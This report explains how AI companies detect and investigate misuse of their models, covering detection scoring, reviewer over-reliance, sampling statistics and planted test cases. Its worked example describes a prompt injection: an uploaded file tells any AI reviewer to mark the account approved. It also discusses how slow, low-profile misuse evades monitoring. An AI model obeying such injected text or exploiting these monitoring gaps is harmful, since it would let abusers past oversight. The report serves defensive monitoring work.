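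Links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address, can reveal an attacker who has divided the work among them, even if the conversations seem unrelated. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a similar idea in a simulated corporate network. Detection programs first scored events separately, then let suspicion spread between linked people, devices and services. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%.

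Canale's detection programs cost less than $0.0003 per million events to run, but false alarms are a bigger problem. Simple rules for known attack patterns found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Links can also point to the wrong person when attackers use stolen cards or API keys. Someone who asks a few dangerous questions at an ordinary pace, from an account in their own name, may leave nothing unusual in this kind of data.

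### Findings that cite the raw log

Investigators can require the model to support each finding with a record number, a timestamp and an exact quotation in the original language. An ordinary program can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the log. A person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the finding, because an accurate quotation may repeat an attacker's lie or the abused model's exaggeration.

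Citations also don't show what the model left out. Tsegai and colleagues studied five agent designs. When the agents searched for related activity and found no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. But an empty result can also mean the agent searched for the wrong thing. The model should list its searches, and investigators should not accept an empty result as proof that an account is harmless.

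### Whether reviewers correct the model or defer to it

Recent experiments suggest that people often accept a model's mistakes, especially when its conclusion comes with a plausible explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70% of the answers were correct, and each person could consult one kind of supporting material.

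| Material | Answers accepted | Average time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The full article | 71.5% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages found by keyword search | 64.7% | 33.0 seconds |
| A model's explanation | 86.5% | 25.4 seconds |

People who read the explanations caught significantly fewer wrong answers but were just as confident as the others. The participants were not professional investigators, and the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. Those who read the explanations also couldn't open the article. An investigator can open the log, but only if they have time and a reason to.

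Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern when people checked facts in cases where an AI assistant was unsure. On the cases the assistant got wrong, people without help were right 61.5% of the time. Search results and quotations did not make them less accurate (64.0%), but adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict did. After participants had practiced, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy.

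Neither training nor scepticism seems to be enough to stop people from relying too much on AI output. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that people who said they preferred user reviews to AI summaries often followed the summaries.

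Experts can also correct a model successfully. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model. Overseeing cardiologists usually identified these errors, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A doctor can often check a note against their memory of the consultation, but an investigator who reads only a summary has no memory of the log to check it against.

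A company can show reviewers the raw passages and ask for their judgement before revealing the model's. Earlier research described in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that deciding first reduces over-reliance on an AI's advice. However, this makes review slower and exposes reviewers to more distressing material. Security staff in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance above hallucination as a concern, but many were still willing to adopt language models because of competitive pressure.

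### Random review of cleared records

Reviewing every flagged record shows how many flags are wrong, but it can't show misuse that the model missed. Missed cases are among the records the model cleared, so somebody has to read some of those too.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, provides an example from another field. A model screened 2,245 papers and rejected 2,067. People checked all 178 papers it kept and a random sample of 207 it rejected. One paper in the sample was relevant, a rate of 0.48%, but the sample was small enough that the true rate could be as high as 2.66%, or about 55 of the rejected papers.

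The review also reports that the model found 99.1% of the relevant papers in the checked set, but that set included only a tenth of the papers the model had rejected. If the one missed paper in the set represents about ten among all the rejected papers, the model found closer to 92%. A company could make the same mistake by combining all its flagged records with a small sample of cleared ones and treating the result as representative.

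#### What a clean sample proves

If a share p of the cleared records is malicious, the chance that n random records contain no misuse is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p, with 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen cleared records and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. A million cleared records could still include up to about 1,000 missed cases. At three minutes per record, the review would take 150 hours.

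Real misuse may be much rarer than 0.1%. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the model missed five of the 100 malicious ones. A random sample of 3,000 cleared conversations would have about a 1.5% chance of including any of those five. To show that the rate of missed misuse is below five in a million, reviewers would need to read about 600,000 cleared conversations without finding any misuse, which would take 30,000 hours. Random review is better for finding large failures, such as a common type of fraud that the model regularly clears.

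#### When reviewers make mistakes

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognize all the misuse they read. If they recognize only a share r, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(r × n)

If r is 80%, the 3,000 clean records are consistent with up to about 1,250 missed cases in a million, and if r is 50%, with up to 2,000. If reviewers see only the model's summaries, r could be close to zero for misuse that the summaries omit, and a clean sample would then be almost no evidence that the model hadn't missed such misuse.

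Reviewers can also mistake harmless records for misuse. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for the measured rate:

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

If 0.1% of records are misuse, and reviewers catch 90% of them but also wrongly label 0.1% of harmless records as misuse, the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Having a second person check each record labeled as misuse would reduce this error with little extra work, because there should be few such records.

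#### Sampling by risk

Reviewers can find more misuse in the same time if they read more of the riskier records. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this when it estimates how often users see prohibited content. Every item has some chance of entering the sample, but items with higher risk scores have a higher chance and are given less weight in the calculation to compensate. For three types of violation, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

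The gain is smaller when the sample turns up nothing. Suppose that 10,000 of a million cleared records come from accounts with unusual request rates or links to banned users. Reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other 990,000, and find no misuse. By the 3/n rule, the rate of missed misuse in each group is below about 0.2%, which allows up to about 20 missed cases in the first group and 1,980 in the second. Compared with reading 3,000 records chosen at random from the full million, the company learns much more about the suspected accounts but less about the others.

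If the risk score comes from the investigating model, misuse that the model can't recognize will be the least likely to be reviewed. A score based on account links and request rates would be more independent. Pinterest uses a language model to label most of its samples, which cuts costs by more than 90%, and sends a random subset to people. But in a search for missed misuse, an investigating model that also labelled the samples would miss the same kinds of misuse again.

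### Known cases planted in the stream

A company can also add logs of known misuse to the records its model reads and count how many reach a reviewer. This tests the whole pipeline, including whether a refusal or a failed translation causes a case to be lost. If some of the planted cases go to the people who review cleared records, the company can estimate r.

Planted cases can measure failures that are too rare for random review to measure. Suppose the pipeline catches 95 of 100 planted cases and also finds 95 real ones of the same kind. The best estimate is that it missed about five real cases. But with only 100 planted cases, the true miss rate could be from about 2% to 11%, so the number of real cases missed could be between about two and twelve.

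An estimate based on planted cases is reliable only if those cases resemble the missed ones. Cases that the investigating model found in the past are a poor choice because it is already known to recognize them. Cases that began with a victim's complaint or another company's tip are better, but even those can't represent a method that nobody has discovered yet. Canale's full detection system found 61% of attacks in one set of simulations but only 17% of attack types held out when the system was tuned.

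The main burden is upkeep. Staff have to write new cases, remove victims' data from old logs, and make sure nobody bans a real customer or reports a planted attack to the police.

### Confirmation from outside the company

Victims can often settle questions that an investigator can't settle by reading the log. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes extortionists who had broken into an energy company and claimed that they could control the charging current of electric cars in customers' homes. A model can report this accurately, but the company would have to check its own systems to find out whether the claim was true.

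Other companies can see parts of an operation that the log leaves out. Anthropic described how Russian hackers used hotel Wi-Fi systems to send guests malware, and noted that Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Agreement between companies is most convincing when each has its own evidence, and adds little if one company just repeats the other's conclusion or gives the same log to a similar model.

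Outside confirmation can be slow and requires the company to disclose something about the case. A victim may have no useful records or may not know about the break-in. When someone has only asked for help with a future attack, there may be no victim to contact.

### One case from flag to ban

Suppose an account sends a model 40,000 requests in one night, mostly in Russian, for help exploring a clinic's network. The user tells the model that the clinic hired them to test its security. A program flags the request rate, and an investigating model from the same family reads the log.

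The investigating model accepts the user's claim that a clinic hired them, as the abused model did, and labels the work an authorized test. A second model may make the same mistake. But the investigating model has to cite its evidence, and it can cite only the user's own statement. A reviewer therefore contacts the clinic, which says it hired nobody. This shows that both models accepted the same false claim, a weakness that a planted case with the same cover story could have revealed earlier.

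The user has also uploaded a file containing a comment with an instruction for any AI reviewer to treat the account as approved. If the investigating model cites this comment to support its verdict, a person who opens the cited passage will recognize the planted instruction. If the model follows the instruction without citing it, the person checking its work may find it only by reading the file. Either way, the comment doesn't change the request rate or the clinic's answer.

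The last message contains a passage about biological weapons, so the guardrail blocks analysis of that part of the log. A rule that treats refusals as unresolved cases sends that part to a person or a model with different safeguards. A planted case with a similar passage would have shown whether the rule worked.

In another message, the user asks for help with *sliv bazy*. The investigating model translates this as "emptying the database", which sounds like maintenance, but in slang it means leaking it. A reviewer who reads only the English summary has no reason to question the translation, but a Russian speaker who sees the original beside it can correct it. A record of a large transfer out of the clinic's network would support the correction.

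While the reviewer waits for the clinic, the company suspends the account. Once the clinic replies, a person decides whether to ban the account, and staff give the clinic the times and addresses it needs to search its own records. This outcome depended on the request rate. If the account had sent requests slowly and the model had cleared it, a random review of 3,000 records in a million would have had a 0.3% chance of including its log.

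### Decisions that need more than the model's reading

A person should read the raw evidence before any permanent ban, report to the police or public accusation. An accusation against a government or a named individual should also be supported by evidence from outside the log. These decisions can seriously harm an innocent user, and a later correction may not undo the harm.

Closing a serious case needs the same care, because people might not look at it again. Pandey and Bhujang recommend treating a model's output on high-severity alerts as advice rather than a final decision. Canale's system does this with fixed rules that send the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and let the model dismiss others only when it is highly confident.

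Without such limits, the model in Canale's tests removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. With the limits, in one set of simulations, 80% of the attacks the system detected reached analysts whatever the model concluded, and the model dismissed none of the other 25 attacks. In a new set of simulations, it dismissed four attacks, so the limits reduced the danger but did not remove it.

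The main objection to these checks is that they give attackers more time. Anthropic reports that one group went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another intrusion, attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. If the company had waited two days for a victim to reply, the theft would have been over.

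The company can avoid much of this delay by suspending the account temporarily and completing the slower checks before making the suspension permanent. Anthropic began banning GTG-1002's accounts before it finished investigating. But a suspension can interrupt a hospital's software or a genuine security test, and it alerts an attacker, who can then move elsewhere.

Suspending every flagged account would also affect far too many innocent people. In the earlier example, the model flagged 95 malicious conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose the company suspends an account only if its request rate is also suspicious, which is true of 80% of the malicious conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. It would then act on 76 malicious conversations and about 100 harmless ones. Reading all 176 would take about nine hours of work, so several reviewers could reverse most of the mistaken suspensions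 the same day.
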